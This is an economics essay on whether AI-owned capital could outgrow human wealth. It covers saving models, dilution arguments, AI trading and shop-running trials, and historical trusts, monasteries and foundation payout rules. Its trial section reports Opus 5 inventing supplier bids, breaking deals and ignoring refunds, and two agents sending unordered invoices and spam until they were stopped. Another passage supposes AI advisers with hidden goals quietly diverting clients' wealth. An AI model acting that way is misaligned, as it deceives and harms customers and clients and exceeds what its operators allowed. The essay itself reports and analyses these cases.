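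In the main version of Maresca's model, households save about 80% of everything the economy produces in the first year. The one-year interest rate is 10% or 16%, depending on which forecast of AI's arrival households believe. It would be about 3% if wealth had no effect on who controls the AI labor. Maresca calls the saving rates extreme and expects real-world obstacles to moderate them. The model assumes that all households are equally rich and hold the same beliefs about AI.

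Without the contest, saving falls and is negative for the first 5 to 12 years. Households expect to be much richer soon, so they start spending early and run down their capital. People could therefore save more or less in anticipation of AI, depending on whether they think their wealth will determine their place afterwards.

People own the AI labor in this model, so the model has no AI owners. If the saving race did happen, the motive for it would disappear once the AI labor had been handed out, so it would mainly give people a larger head start over any AI owners that came later. Doubling people's wealth before the transition would delay the date when AI owners hold half of all wealth by about 40 years at a 5% return, but by only four years at a 50% return.

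## Would AI owners earn higher returns than people?

Nobody has yet shown that an AI can earn more on its own capital than a person could earn by hiring the same AI. In most trials with real money, AI agents acting on their own have lost some of it. AIs that own capital could still have a lasting advantage if they can make investments that most people cannot, or if the AIs that invest people's money keep part of the gains.

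If people and AI owners save the same fraction of their income, the gap between their wealth growth rates is that fraction times the difference in returns. Suppose both reinvest 60%, people earn 5% and AI owners earn 7%. AI wealth then grows 1.2 percentage points a year faster, and AI owners that start with 1% of all wealth hold half of it after about 380 years. They would need a return of about 7.9% to gain on people as fast as the AI owners in the earlier example, which reinvested 95%.

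The advantage has to last. If AI owners earned 20% for ten years, during a boom that people missed, and 5% from then on, their share would rise from 1% to 2.4% and stop there.

### Landowners and mill owners

A commenter on Trammell and Patel's essay predicted that people's share of capital would fall to roughly zero, relying on an argument in the blogger Beren's *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment*. Beren compares people to the landed aristocracy before the Industrial Revolution. Industrialists who had started with one mill or mine overtook the landowners within a century or two, even though the landowners had held most of the capital, controlled politics, and seemed well placed to own the factories and railways.

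Part of the explanation is that the form of capital changed. Farmland paid a predictable rent. Factories earned more, though less reliably, and an owner who succeeded with one could build another. An aristocrat who kept his money in land missed this growth. He would have missed much of it even if he had invested in every existing business, because much of the growth came from firms that did not exist yet. Many of those firms needed little outside money after the first loan, so their founders kept most of the gains.

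The other part is information. A landlord knew roughly what a field would yield and could charge a tenant nearly all of the surplus. He did not know what the field was worth to someone planning a cotton mill, so he charged too little and the mill owner kept the difference. Beren expects AI agents to be in the mill owner's position, because they would understand the new industries better than the people who lent them money or bought their shares. For example, an AI that founded two companies might know that one was worth $1 million and the other $3 million. If human investors could not tell them apart and offered $2 million for either, the AI would sell them the one worth $1 million.

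Beren argues that if even 1% of the value leaks to AIs in each round of growth, people's share shrinks geometrically. This is true, but a 1% leak would take an extremely long time to matter. If AI owners captured 1% of the gains on people's capital, people would still hold about 93% of all wealth after total wealth had grown a thousandfold. They would hold about 25% with a 20% leak and about 3% with a 50% leak. Beren guesses that incumbents have historically kept less than half of the new value, which would imply a leak of more than 50%. But the newcomers who got the rest were people, and land reform and revolutions also took a lot from the old landowners.

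### Who owns the founders?

An index fund is the usual choice for investors who don't know which companies will succeed. It holds shares in all the large listed companies, in proportion to their value, so its investors earn the average return on those companies, less a small fee. An AI that was very good at trading shares would gain mostly at the expense of other active traders, not index fund investors. The fund would still miss a company's early years, because it can't buy shares until the company lists on a stock exchange, when the price already reflects much of the company's success.

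People who own a house and no shares are closer to the landowners in Beren's story. Trammell and Patel report that 42% of Americans held no stock in 2022, and that real estate makes up about half the wealth of the poorest half. They think a cheap house is worse suited than almost any other asset to benefit from automation. The land under it doesn't help much either, since the price of the median American house would buy more than 400 acres of pasture in Montana.

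Anyone who wants a share of the gains from AI has to own a wide range of businesses that use it, not just AI developers. Trammell and Patel point out that most of the profit from a new technology has usually gone to the owners of whatever it makes more valuable, as railroads enriched the people who bought and sold the goods they carried.

Beren's argument also depends on AI founders keeping what they make, and Trammell and Patel expect that they won't. They argue that founders and early employees have kept the biggest new fortunes from going entirely to the biggest past investors, and that this will stop once entrepreneurs are themselves capital that people own and bequeath. If a person owns the AI that builds the mill, the mill owner's gains go to that person. The disagreement is therefore mainly about who will own the AI founders, and under present law somebody nearly always would. Beren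 sees little direct economic incentive to build agents that work for nobody, and expects them to come from mistakes, hostile people, or a gradual increase in autonomy.

### Returns that only large investors can reach

A large private investor can buy into a young company years before an index fund does. According to Trammell and Patel, private firms held 8% of American corporate capital in 2000 and hold 19% today, excluding financial companies. They attribute the increase mainly to the growing importance of intangible assets such as proprietary technology. An unfinished invention is harder for outsiders to value than a fleet of trucks, and publishing the details would help competitors. Small investors who cannot investigate the company therefore offer less for its shares than large investors who can, and the company stays private.

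Suppose listed companies return 5% and private ones 10%. An investor who held both in proportion to their total value would earn about 6%, one percentage point more than someone with an index fund of listed companies. An investor who held only private companies would earn five points more, but with a greater risk of picking badly.

Whether an AI owner could invest in private companies would depend mostly on how much it owned. In the United States, sellers of unregistered shares mostly limit themselves to "accredited" investors. A company or trust usually qualifies once it has more than $5 million in assets, so a shop with $100,000 would not. Sellers also want to know whose money they are taking, which would be a problem for an AI owner if nobody could say who was behind it. But it could always invest in a private company it founded.

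A rich AI owner would have much the same access to investments as a sovereign wealth fund or a billionaire's family office. Trammell and Patel cite Piketty's finding that between 1980 and 2010 the largest American university endowments earned higher returns than smaller ones, because they could hire better managers and choose from more investments. This advantage comes from being large, so rich people have it too. Since they own most human wealth, unequal access would probably cause larger differences in returns among people than between people and AI owners. Trammell and Patel add that AI could narrow the gap between large and small investors by making intangible assets easier to value or small savings easier to pool, but they doubt the gap would disappear.

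### The same adviser for everyone

Trammell and Patel think investing talent will stop mattering once AIs do the investing, because everyone who spends the same amount on advice will be able to buy equally good advice. If they are right, an AI owner has no advantage over a person with the same amount of money who uses the same model and follows its advice.

Trammell and Patel allow for two exceptions. One is that good advice may not cost much more for a large fortune than for a small one. A $1,000-a-year service costs 1% of a $100,000 portfolio but only 0.001% of a $100 million one. The other is private knowledge, such as decades of a trading firm's own data, which might help the firm get more from a given amount of AI than an outsider could, at least for a while. They expect such knowledge to lose its value, and doubt that the Knights Templar, who were big investors in their day, would do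 especially well with AI now.

Even if an AI adviser gives people equally capable advice, it may not be as loyal to their interests. Its developer might earn commissions on the products it recommends, as some human advisers do. The conflict is worse if the adviser owns capital itself, because it can buy an unusually good investment for its own account first and offer the client whatever remains. Training might also have given it goals of its own that the client doesn't know about.

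The client would have trouble noticing. If a portfolio's yearly return typically differs from the market's by ten percentage points in either direction, it takes about 400 years of results to distinguish a shortfall of one point a year from bad luck with reasonable confidence. Examining the individual trades would be much quicker, but the client would probably need another AI to do it.

Small losses of this kind could matter more than a difference in investing skill. Suppose people and AIs both earn 5% a year and reinvest 60% of those earnings, and AI advisers that own capital divert 1% of people's wealth to themselves every year. If the AIs started with 1% of all wealth, they would own half of it after about 68 years. Many human fund managers already charge about 1% a year, but that money stays with people.

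### AI agents running businesses

Much of the evidence on how AI agents run a business comes from Andon Labs, the company behind Andon Market. *Vending-Bench* (Petersson 2025) tested language models on running a simulated vending machine. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o3-mini made a profit in most runs, but every model had some runs that failed, for example because the model lost track of an order or misread a delivery schedule. After some of these mistakes, the models went into long "meltdowns" from which they rarely recovered.

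A harder version starts the agent with $500 and lasts a simulated year, with suppliers who may try to cheat it and customers who demand refunds. On the September 2026 leaderboard of Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, GPT-6 Astra came first with an average final balance of $15,515 (± $1,074) over five runs. Claude Opus 5 came second with $11,182 (± $2,094). The best score has been rising by about $822 a month. Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy could make roughly $63,000, about four times Astra's result, according to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*.

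Astra's $500 grew 31-fold, but most of the gain was pay for Astra's work rather than a return on capital. A second $500 would not have earned another $15,000, because one vending machine can serve only a limited number of customers. This is better evidence that AI owners could earn a starting fortune by working than that they could keep multiplying a large one.

Some of the agents also made their money dishonestly. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that Opus 5 invented bids from suppliers, broke agreements with rival agents and ignored complaints that should have led to refunds. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports finding no deception by the earlier Opus 4.8, which fixed prices less often than its predecessors but also earned less. A real business that behaved like Opus 5 would risk lawsuits and lost customers, so some of these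 profits might not be possible outside the simulation.

Real shops run by AI have been less profitable. In Project Vend, which Anthropic and Andon Labs started in mid-2025, Claude ran a small office shop for several weeks and at first lost money, partly through a discount scheme, according to IntuitionLabs. In December 2025, Anthropic and the *Wall Street Journal* gave one agent $1,000 to run a kiosk in the newsroom, with a second agent as its chief executive. Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits* reports that the kiosk agent bought a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish, and ended in financial ruin.

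Andon Market began with $100,000, a three-year lease and the goal of making a profit, according to KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco*. Its AI manager, Luna, predicted a profit within three months, which the founders thought unlikely. The shop had not made a profit by late April, when SFist's *AI Store Manager Paying Female Employees Less, Can't Stop Ordering Candles* (2026) appeared. *When an AI Agent Opens a New Store* reports revenue of only $2,000 at the time, and quotes one founder as saying that Luna could do each task but might lack something "more strategic". These are early figures, and few shops run by people make money in their first weeks.

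AI models did worst in Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026), which gave seven leading models $300 each, a computer, a bank account and 72 hours to make as much money as they could. They made no sales. Together they spent $360 of their $2,100, and their computing cost about $2,800 more. Qwen 3.8 invoiced strangers $12,350 for work they had not ordered, and Grok 4.5 sent so much unwanted email to job seekers that one of them complained publicly. Bottleneck Labs stopped both agents and canceled the invoices. Almost every agent also chose to spend most of its time asleep.

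Computing cost about $400 per agent, more than the capital each one had. At that pace, computing would cost an agent about $49,000 a year, somewhat more than the $40,000 in the earlier upkeep example.

### AI agents as investors

Trading contests come closer to measuring a return on capital. In the first season of Alpha Arena, which the startup Nof1 ran in late 2025, six models each traded cryptocurrency with $10,000 for just over two weeks, according to Protos' *LLM crypto trading contest finds LLMs can’t trade crypto*. Qwen3 Max finished with the most, $12,231, and GPT-5 with the least, $4,126, according to ForkLog's *Four Out of Six AI Models Suffer Losses in Trading Tournament*. Based on ForkLog's final balances, the six models together lost about 30% of their starting money.

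Eight models then traded American technology stocks in four contests, with $10,000 for each contest. Together they lost about a third of the money, and only 6 of the 32 results were profits, according to ThinkAdvisor (2026). Grok 4.20 made four of those profits and gained 12% on average, as ForkLog's *AI Model Grok 4.2 Triumphs in Trading Tournament* reports. The contests covered the same kind of stock over about two weeks, so one lucky view of the market, rather than skill, could explain all four profits. An earlier version of Grok had finished second to last in the cryptocurrency season.

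Other contests have had similar results. ThinkAdvisor describes a survey of 11 of them by Jim Moran, who writes the blog Flat Circle. Every contest had at least one profitable model, but the median model made money in only two. In KellyBench, eight AI systems bet on a re-created season of English soccer, and models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all lost money, according to Ars Technica's *AI models are terrible at betting on soccer* (2026). People do not reliably beat the market either, and most actively managed funds trail it.

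Contests this short could not detect an advantage of the size that matters for dilution. An extra two percentage points a year comes to less than 0.1% in two weeks, while an ordinary stock portfolio can easily move by 4% in that time. Researchers cannot simply test the models on old market data, because the training data for a 2026 model already includes what happened in March 2020.

AI may also be able to trade better than public results suggest. The Alpha Arena models are about a year old, and Moran thinks the same agents would perform better inside a hedge fund with its own research and faster trading. Alexander Izydorczyk, a former head of data science at the hedge fund Coatue, has seen no AI trading bot with a lasting edge, but he expects anyone who builds one to keep quiet about it.

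Even very high profits in these trials would not show whether AI owners earn more than people, because the money belonged to people or their companies, which could have kept any profit. If Astra someday runs vending machines better than anyone else, a person can buy the machines and hire Astra to run them. A test would have to compare an AI investing for itself with the same AI investing the same amount for a client, and none of these trials did that.

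## What happened to past owners that never died and seldom spent?

No institution that outlived its founder has ever owned most of a large country's wealth, although some had centuries to acquire it. Monasteries, trusts and foundations can all hold property indefinitely, and a few founders ordered that nearly all the income be reinvested. Most of these owners ended up with far less than compound interest would have produced. Some of the reasons would apply equally to an AI owner, while others would hardly apply.

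### Church land and the dead hand

Medieval English kings drew part of their revenue from the deaths of landholders. An heir paid to take over the land. If the heir was a child, the lord ran the estate and kept the profits until the child came of age. If the holder had committed treason, the king took the land. An abbey never died, was never a child and could not commit treason, so this revenue stopped once it owned the land. Lawyers called this mortmain, French for "dead hand", because the land might as well have belonged to the dead.

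A statute of Edward I in 1279 prohibited transfers of land to the church. In practice, kings sold exemptions, so it worked partly as a tax on gifts to the church. Landholders had also been selling land to buyers who then held it as their tenants, which left the lords higher up with less to collect. A related statute in 1290 required the buyer to take the seller's place as tenant of the seller's lord.

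Historians have rough estimates of the church's share of wealth, though no single starting sum. Those working from Domesday Book, a royal survey of 1086, estimate that the church held about a quarter of England's landed wealth. Estimates for the 1530s mostly fall between a fifth and a third. If the church's holdings had grown half a percentage point a year faster than everyone else's, its share would have risen from a quarter in 1086 to about three quarters by 1536.

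Like an AI owner, the church had a long life, but it did not save at a high rate. It could rarely sell its land, but it was free to spend the income. Monks lived on that income, put up buildings, and fed travelers and the poor. Abbeys grew largely because people gave them land, which is why the kings tried to control gifts.

Between 1536 and 1540, Henry VIII closed more than 800 religious houses and took their property, even though about thirty abbots had seats in the House of Lords. The Crown sold or gave away most of the land within a generation.

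### Peter Thellusson's will

Peter Thellusson, a London merchant who died in 1797, came much closer to creating an owner that saved everything. He left most of his fortune, about £600,000 plus some land, to trustees who had to add all the income to the capital until the last of his nine living male descendants had died. They were then to hand the money to the oldest male descendant alive.

One well-known forecast put the eventual fortune at between £19 million and £38.4 million, according to Sitkoff's *The Lurking Rule Against Accumulations of Income* (2005). The family went to court, where their lawyers accused Thellusson of "posthumous avarice". The Lord Chancellor called the plan "unkind and illiberal" but upheld it, as did the House of Lords in 1805.

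When the last of the nine died in 1856, the trust held less than £1 million. Its original £600,000 had grown by less than 0.9% a year over 59 years. At 5% a year, it would have grown to £10.7 million.

Sitkoff blames trust fees and commissions, the cost of court supervision, and legal rules that steered trustees toward mortgages and bonds. Edwin Mellen Press, which published the historian Patrick Polden's book on the will, describes a lawsuit that lasted more than half a century. Cautious investment cannot explain the whole shortfall. Even a 3% annual return would have produced £3.4 million before costs, so at that rate costs and losses would have had to consume more than two percentage points a year.

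### The rules against perpetuities and accumulations

Since the late 17th century, English judges had limited how long people could tie up property. Under their rule against perpetuities, a future right to property is void unless it is certain from the start to "vest" or fail no later than 21 years after the death of some relevant person who was alive when the gift took effect. A right vests when it is settled who has it and no condition remains to be met.

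The Ministry of Justice's *Perpetuities and Accumulations Act 2009* (2009), a set of notes on England's current statute, gives two examples. A man may leave property to the first of A's children to reach 21, because any child who reaches that age will do so within 21 years of A's death. If none of A's children is a doctor yet, he cannot leave it to the first to become one, because that might happen 30 years after A dies. Although the rule sets no date on which a trust must end, it ensures that everyone with a claim is eventually known, and those people can then agree to break up the trust and take the money.

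Thellusson's will obeyed this rule, since it measured time by the lives of people already born. Parliament therefore passed a second rule, in the Accumulations Act 1800, while the case was still in the courts. The Ministry of Justice says people had feared that unlimited accumulation might threaten the nation's economic independence or even the power of the Crown. The Act did not apply to Thellusson's own will. It allowed later trusts to add income to capital for only one of four periods:

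- the life of the person who set up the trust;
- 21 years from that person's death;
- the childhood of anyone alive or conceived at that death;
- the childhood of anyone who would have been entitled to the income if they were an adult.

A 1964 act added two more choices: 21 years from the date of the gift, and the childhood of anyone alive or conceived on that date. It also let people choose a fixed perpetuity period of up to 80 years, and required courts to wait and see whether a right vested in time instead of voiding it at once.

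England's 2009 act replaced the old perpetuity periods with a single period of 125 years for most new trusts, and abolished the limit on accumulating income except for charities. A charitable trust can accumulate income for 21 years, or until its founder dies if its terms say so, unless a court or the Charity Commission allows longer. A private trust can accumulate income for as long as it lasts, though the perpetuity rule still limits this in effect. Thellusson's plan would be lawful today. At 5% a year, before tax and costs, £1 million left to accumulate for 125 years would become about £445 million.

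Lawmakers relaxed the rules because the danger had not appeared. In a paper on similar reforms, the Scottish Law Commission points out that South Africa never had either rule and does not seem to have suffered for it. The commission still thought a long trust could adapt badly to changed circumstances, and proposed letting a court alter a private trust's purposes after 25 years. All of this concerns trusts that eventually pay somebody, so it is less reassuring about an owner that never has to pay anyone.

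### Franklin's two hundred years

Benjamin Franklin died in 1790 and left £1,000 each to Boston and Philadelphia. Each city was to lend its money to young craftsmen at 5% interest and add the interest to the fund. Franklin calculated that each fund would grow to £131,000 after a century. Each city would then spend £100,000 on public works and lend out the rest for another hundred years. At the end of that period, the city and its state would share about £4.06 million, or $18 million at the 1790 exchange rate.

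Sitkoff reports that by 1990 Boston's fund held less than $5 million and Philadelphia's less than half as much. The table compares both funds with Thellusson's. The growth rates for Franklin's funds add back the three quarters of each fund that the city was meant to pay out at the halfway point, assuming it did so.

| Fund | Starting sum | Result at 5% a year | Actual result | Actual growth per year |
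|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thellusson, 1797–1856 | £600,000 | £10.7 million | Under £1 million | Under 0.9% |
| Franklin, Boston, 1790–1990 | £1,000 | $18 million | Under $5 million | At most 4.3% |
| Franklin, Philadelphia, 1790–1990 | £1,000 | $18 million | Under $2.5 million | Under 4% |

Sitkoff counts both of Franklin's funds as failures. Boston's looks more like a near miss, because its growth fell short by only about 0.7 percentage points a year, though that reduced the final sum by nearly three quarters. Franklin based his loans on craft apprenticeships, which largely disappeared as factories spread, so the cities had to find other uses for the money. Part of Boston's paid for a technical college that still exists.

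Even if the funds had fully succeeded, their share of American wealth would have shrunk. A sum that earns 5% a year for two hundred years, with nothing paid out, grows about 17,000-fold. By the usual estimates, American output in current dollars grew about 30,000-fold over the same period. Immigrants, new land and savings from wages all added to what other people owned. Under full automation, much less new wealth would come from wages.

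### A foundation that owns a drug company

The Novo Nordisk Foundation in Denmark is a better case for compounding. It has no owners, and it controls the drug maker Novo Nordisk through an investment company, Novo Holdings. Its history goes back to 1922, when the physiologist August Krogh obtained the right to make insulin in Scandinavia. It therefore began with a license rather than a sum of money whose growth could be forecast.

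The foundation does not have to spend a fixed percentage of its assets. Its board makes grants from Novo Holdings' earnings, but must keep enough for what the Novo Nordisk Foundation's *Annual Report 2025* calls "reasonable consolidation", such as buying new shares when its companies raise capital. In 2025 the foundation awarded a record DKK 11.8 billion in grants and charitable investments, about 1.7% of the DKK 694 billion in assets that Novo Holdings' *Investments* reports for the end of that year. Many American foundations have to spend a larger share.

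Novo Holdings' investments other than its controlling stakes have returned an average of 8.6% a year over ten years. If all its assets earned that much and the foundation gave away 1.7% a year, the foundation would reinvest about four fifths of its income and double its wealth roughly every ten years.

Its wealth has been far less steady than that. The assets fell by 34% in 2025, from €142 billion to €93 billion, according to BioSpace's *Novo Holdings assets fell 34% in 2025 as its namesake drugmaker struggled*. The loss equals about six years of growth at the rate in the example. It came from a drop in Novo Nordisk's share price, not from spending. The other investments returned 9.2%, or 2.3% after accounting for a fall in the dollar, according to Fierce Biotech's *Novo Holdings sees assets shrink by a 3rd*. The foundation became very rich because one company's drugs sold very well, and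 it takes large losses when that company does badly. An AI owner that kept most of its wealth in the business it founded would run the same risk.

### Dynasty trusts

In 1986, Congress gave American families a new reason to keep money in trust when it revised its tax on transfers that skip a generation. Each person can pass on a certain amount free of federal taxes on gifts and inheritances, $1 million during life in 2005 and $15 million in 2026. Money placed in a trust under this exemption stays free of those taxes for as long as the trust lasts. The rule against perpetuities was the main limit on how long a trust could last, so states began to repeal it for trusts. Lawyers call the resulting long-lived trusts dynasty trusts.

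Sitkoff and Schanzenbach (2005), in *Jurisdictional Competition for Trust Funds*, counted twenty states that had done this by the end of 2004. They estimated from banks' reports to federal regulators that about $100 billion had moved as a result through 2003, roughly a tenth of the trust assets in those reports. Only states that did not tax the income of trusts from elsewhere gained any business. Schanzenbach and Sitkoff found in *Perpetuities or Taxes* (2006) that states that repealed the rule before the 1986 tax was introduced gained none. Most founders therefore seem to have wanted the tax saving more than control over their descendants.

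According to the law blog The Volokh Conspiracy, most states now allow perpetual or nearly perpetual trusts, and the $100 billion figure excludes trustees that are not federally regulated banks. Cronan (2023), in *And the Heirs of His Trust Corpus*, calls such trusts a fast-growing and underreported problem and compares them to the fee tail, an old form of ownership that required land to pass down a bloodline. English landholders eventually escaped the fee tail through staged lawsuits that turned the land into property they could sell.

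Under the usual terms, the trustee decides how much to pay the family and adds the rest to the capital. A $10 million trust that earned 5% a year and paid out nothing would hold $1.3 billion after a century. Sitkoff cites a Chicago bank that charged $67,500 a year for a trust of that size in 2004, or about 0.7%. If the trust paid fees at that rate and a quarter of its return in tax, it would hold about $200 million instead.

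Sitkoff argues that accumulation cannot concentrate wealth unless trustees outperform all other investments. This is wrong, because a trust that earns only the average return still grows faster than the holdings of owners who reinvest less. His argument that fees and higher tax rates slow the growth of trusts is stronger, although these costs reduce a trust's share of wealth only if other owners avoid them.

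A few courts have also stopped plans for permanent saving. In 1999, Maine's highest court struck out a will's instruction that trustees reinvest a quarter of a trust's income every year for as long as the trust could last, and gave that part of the property to the dead man's heirs. The same instruction would probably be valid in Delaware, which has abolished the rule against accumulations.

It is too early to know how rich dynasty trusts will become. Most are less than forty years old, and Sitkoff and Schanzenbach point out that the first people to benefit from the longer period may be the founder's great-great-grandchildren. These trusts also make no public filings.

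### Which limits would bind an AI owner less?

These cases are a poor sample because they are famous. People remember Thellusson because the forecast for his fortune was so wrong, and study the Novo Nordisk Foundation because it became enormous. Thousands of small trusts and charities closed, merged or spent their money without leaving much of a record. If a thousand funds each had a 1% chance of losing everything every year, about 134 would survive two centuries, and a historian who studied only those would overstate the group's growth by about a percentage point a year. The cases are more useful for showing how long-lived owners lose money than for estimating how fast their wealth grows.

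Of the limits on past owners, an AI owner would most completely escape spending on people. Monks lived on the income of their abbeys, Franklin's cities had public works to build, and the Novo Nordisk Foundation exists to give money away. Even a trustee with full discretion can have trouble refusing the family, because a beneficiary can ask a court to review the decision. An AI owner has no residual claimant who could bring such a case, and it would spend heavily only if its own goals required it.

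The old legal limits would not bind an AI owner much either, because both apply to trusts and similar arrangements. A company or foundation owns its property outright, so no future right has to vest by a certain date. Before 2009, England's limit on accumulation did not cover trusts that companies set up. The mortmain statute of 1279 is a closer precedent because it applied to a type of owner, regardless of how that owner planned to use the land.

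An AI owner would avoid some of the costs that held trusts back. It could manage its own investments without paying a trustee, though it would have to pay for computing. If a rich man left his fortune to an AI system, his children would have the same reason to sue as Thellusson's. That risk would not arise if the AI had earned its capital from customers.

These owners invested poorly because the law limited what trustees could hold and because their instructions were rigid. Only the first would be less of a problem for AI. Modern law lets American trustees hold almost any kind of asset, and an AI owner outside a trust would have at least that much freedom. But Franklin's instructions suited the economy of 1790, and a program with equally rigid instructions would become just as outdated. A program that could revise its strategy might avoid this, but it might also revise its saving rate.

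Confiscation would be at least as great a danger to an AI owner as it was to the monasteries. The monasteries had centuries of legal title, seats in Parliament and many supporters, and Henry VIII still took everything within about four years. Unlike an abbey with its fields, an AI owner could spread its assets across several countries, but it would have no vote and perhaps few people willing to defend it.

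## What have minimum-spending rules done to charitable foundations?

Since 1969, American law has required private foundations to spend a minimum amount every year. A private foundation is a charity that usually gets its money from one person, family or company, invests it, and makes grants to other charities. Most must now distribute about 5% of their investments annually. A legal minimum on what an owner must spend or give away is called a payout floor. Foundations have still grown in dollars under this rule, but a typical old foundation that receives no new gifts probably holds a smaller share of the country's wealth than it once did.

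### Why Congress acted

Donors get a tax deduction as soon as they give money to a foundation, even if no working charity receives any of it for decades. Before 1969, a charity could lose its tax exemption if its accumulated income was "unreasonable in amount or duration", according to *Mandatory Distributions*, a chapter in a handbook on foundation tax law. There was no specific limit on the amount or the time.

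Congress considered stricter rules several times. In 1950, a House committee proposed taxing investment income that foundations did not promptly distribute, according to Caplin & Drysdale's *The 1969 Private Foundation Law*. In 1964, Congress raised the limit on deductible gifts from 20% to 30% of a donor's income, except for gifts to private foundations. HistPhil (2020) reports that the Senate Finance Committee objected to foundations investing the gifts because this delayed the money's use for charity.

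A 1965 Treasury study found that some foundations had accumulated wealth while doing little for charity, according to the Rockefeller Archive Center's *From Populist Crusade to Comprehensive Regulation*. *Distribution Requirements for Foundations*, a 1976 paper by the Treasury economist Eugene Steuerle, summarizes the study's objections that good causes were going without money and that certain foundations were prolonging their own existence indefinitely. The study also noted that a foundation could accumulate wealth even if it distributed every dividend, because the shares it held could rise in price. It therefore recommended that each foundation distribute the greater of its actual income and a set percentage of its assets.

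### From 6% to 5%

The Tax Reform Act of 1969 adopted this rule. The administration and the House wanted a 5% rate, but Senator Charles Percy won a 6% rate, which the Treasury would adjust each year as interest rates changed. Steuerle reports that some supporters of the higher rate did not want foundations to last forever. An earlier attempt to limit their lifespan had failed.

The minimum spending rate for new foundations moved between 5.25% and 6% from 1970 to 1975, and the Treasury set it at 6.75% for 1976. By then, the stock market had fallen steeply and trustees were alarmed. In October 1976, Congress switched to a fixed rate of 5% and backdated the change to the start of that tax year, so the 6.75% rate never took effect.

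The income test lasted longer, until Congress removed it in 1981 for tax years beginning in 1982 or later, according to the amendment notes in the U.S. Code's *Internal Revenue Code § 4942* (2015). Before the change, a foundation whose interest, dividends, rents and short-term gains exceeded the percentage requirement had to distribute all of that income, minus the cost of earning it. This nearly banned saving ordinary income, but foundations could still grow through long-term capital gains, which did not count as income.

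For example, a foundation with $100 million in bonds paying 9% had to distribute $9 million. A foundation with the same amount in shares that paid 3% in dividends and rose by 6% had to distribute only $5 million and could keep the other $4 million. With inflation at 6%, the first foundation would have lost 6% of its purchasing power a year. Steuerle thought that the income test penalized cautious investors for no good reason, and that Congress should raise the percentage if it wanted foundations to distribute more.

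### The calculation for $100 million

Suppose a foundation owned investments worth an average of $100 million during 2025. It had no debts and received $5 million in interest, dividends and realized gains. Under the 2025 instructions from the Internal Revenue Service, the IRS, it would work out its minimum as follows:

1. It averages the monthly values of its listed securities and its cash. It values most other assets once a year, though an independent appraisal of real estate can serve for five years. It leaves out anything it uses directly for charity, such as a museum building, but not the office from which it manages its investments.
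2. It subtracts 1.5% as cash for running expenses, which leaves $98.5 million.
3. It takes 5% of that, or $4,925,000.
4. It subtracts its federal tax on investment income, which at 1.39% comes to $69,500. The result is $4,855,500, and the foundation has until the end of 2026 to distribute it.

Grants to ordinary public charities count toward the minimum, as do the reasonable costs of making those grants and purchases of property for charitable use. A low-interest loan to a charity can also count, but when the charity repays it, the foundation has to distribute that money again. A foundation can also count money it sets aside for a specific project, usually for up to five years.

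A grant to an organization that the foundation controls, or to most other private foundations, counts toward the minimum only if the recipient spends it on charity by the end of the following year. According to an IRS training text, without such a rule several foundations could pass their income among themselves.

If this foundation distributed $6 million for 2025, it could use the extra $1,144,500 to reduce its minimum over the next five years. But this helps only if it later gives less than the original minimum. In one IRS example, a foundation with a $100,000 credit from five years ago gives exactly its minimum this year and loses the whole credit.

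A foundation that distributes $1 million too little owes a 30% tax, or $300,000, and another $300,000 for each further year or part of a year until it makes up the shortfall. According to the IRS's *Taxes on failure to distribute income*, a second tax of 100% applies if it hasn't made up the shortfall within 90 days of being notified by the agency. It owes both taxes in addition to the missing distribution, so at ordinary investment returns it can't gain by keeping the money and paying the penalty.

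### A limit on owning companies

The 1969 act also limited how much of one business a foundation may own. A foundation and its insiders, including its large donors, their relatives and its managers, can together hold no more than 20% of a company's voting stock. The limit is 35% if an outsider controls the company, and a foundation can always hold 2%. If it owns too much, it pays a tax of 10% of the excess, then 200% if it still does not sell. The Treasury had proposed the 20% limit to remedy unfair competition from foundation-owned businesses.

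These rules would bar the Novo Nordisk Foundation from controlling its drug company as it does now. The payout floor would also require it to distribute roughly DKK 35 billion a year, about three times what it awarded in 2025.

The cap does not limit a foundation's total wealth, because a foundation could hold just under 20% of every company on the stock exchange. It also does not force foundations to diversify. *Investing with Purpose* (Binfarè and Zimmerschied, 2023) found that more than a tenth of the largest foundations keep over 30% of their investments in a single stock.

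Since 2018, a foundation has been able to own a whole company if it acquired all the company's shares without buying them, for instance as a gift. The donor's family cannot work for the company. Within 120 days of the end of each year, the company must pay the foundation all its operating profit, apart from taxes and a reasonable reserve. A company owned this way therefore has little room to grow by reinvesting its profits.

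### Floor or target?

The typical foundation distributes only slightly more than the law requires. Flannery (2023) found from tax returns that the median payout rate stayed just above the 5% minimum from 2015 to 2021. So in each of those years, about half of foundations paid out roughly the minimum or less. A foundation can lawfully pay out less than the minimum if it has credit for exceeding it in earlier years.

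Binfarè and Zimmerschied report that in 2016 private foundations held about $900 billion and distributed nearly $65 billion, or about 7%. Just over 1,000 of them held 63% of the assets and made half of the distributions, which works out to about 5.7% of assets for this group and nearly 10% for the rest. Many small foundations have no large endowment and pass on each year's gifts soon after receiving them, which raises the average and makes it a poor guide to the foundations that accumulate wealth.

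This probably explains much of the disagreement over whether the floor has become a target. ThinkAdvisor's *Smaller Private Foundations Gave Out Much More Than Required in 2014* (2015) reports that 769 foundations with less than $50 million each gave, as a group, well above the minimum. The data came from Foundation Source, which had those foundations as clients. Studies of Michigan foundations found that they regarded 5% as a "floor, not a ceiling", according to the Johnson Center's *An Evaluation of Private Foundation Model Portfolios, Investment Returns, & Payout Rates* (2021). But Candid, which collects data on nonprofits, writes that the typical foundation calculates its payout rate rather than choosing it strategically, and that the floor works as a ceiling.

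The clustering near 5% suggests that many foundations aim for the minimum, but it does not establish that they would give more without one. Some would surely give less, as the Novo Nordisk Foundation does. Others might choose about 5% anyway, because that is close to what a fund can spend if it is to last. Foundations do sometimes respond to need. Binfarè and Zimmerschied found that they spend more after natural disasters in their home states.

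### Growth after the payout

A foundation that distributes 5% of its assets each year saves nothing at a 5% return. Like anyone who spends a fixed share of their wealth, it saves a larger share of its income as returns rise. At a 50% return it could reinvest 90% of its income, so a 5% spending floor would do little to slow the growth of AI-owned wealth in a boom.

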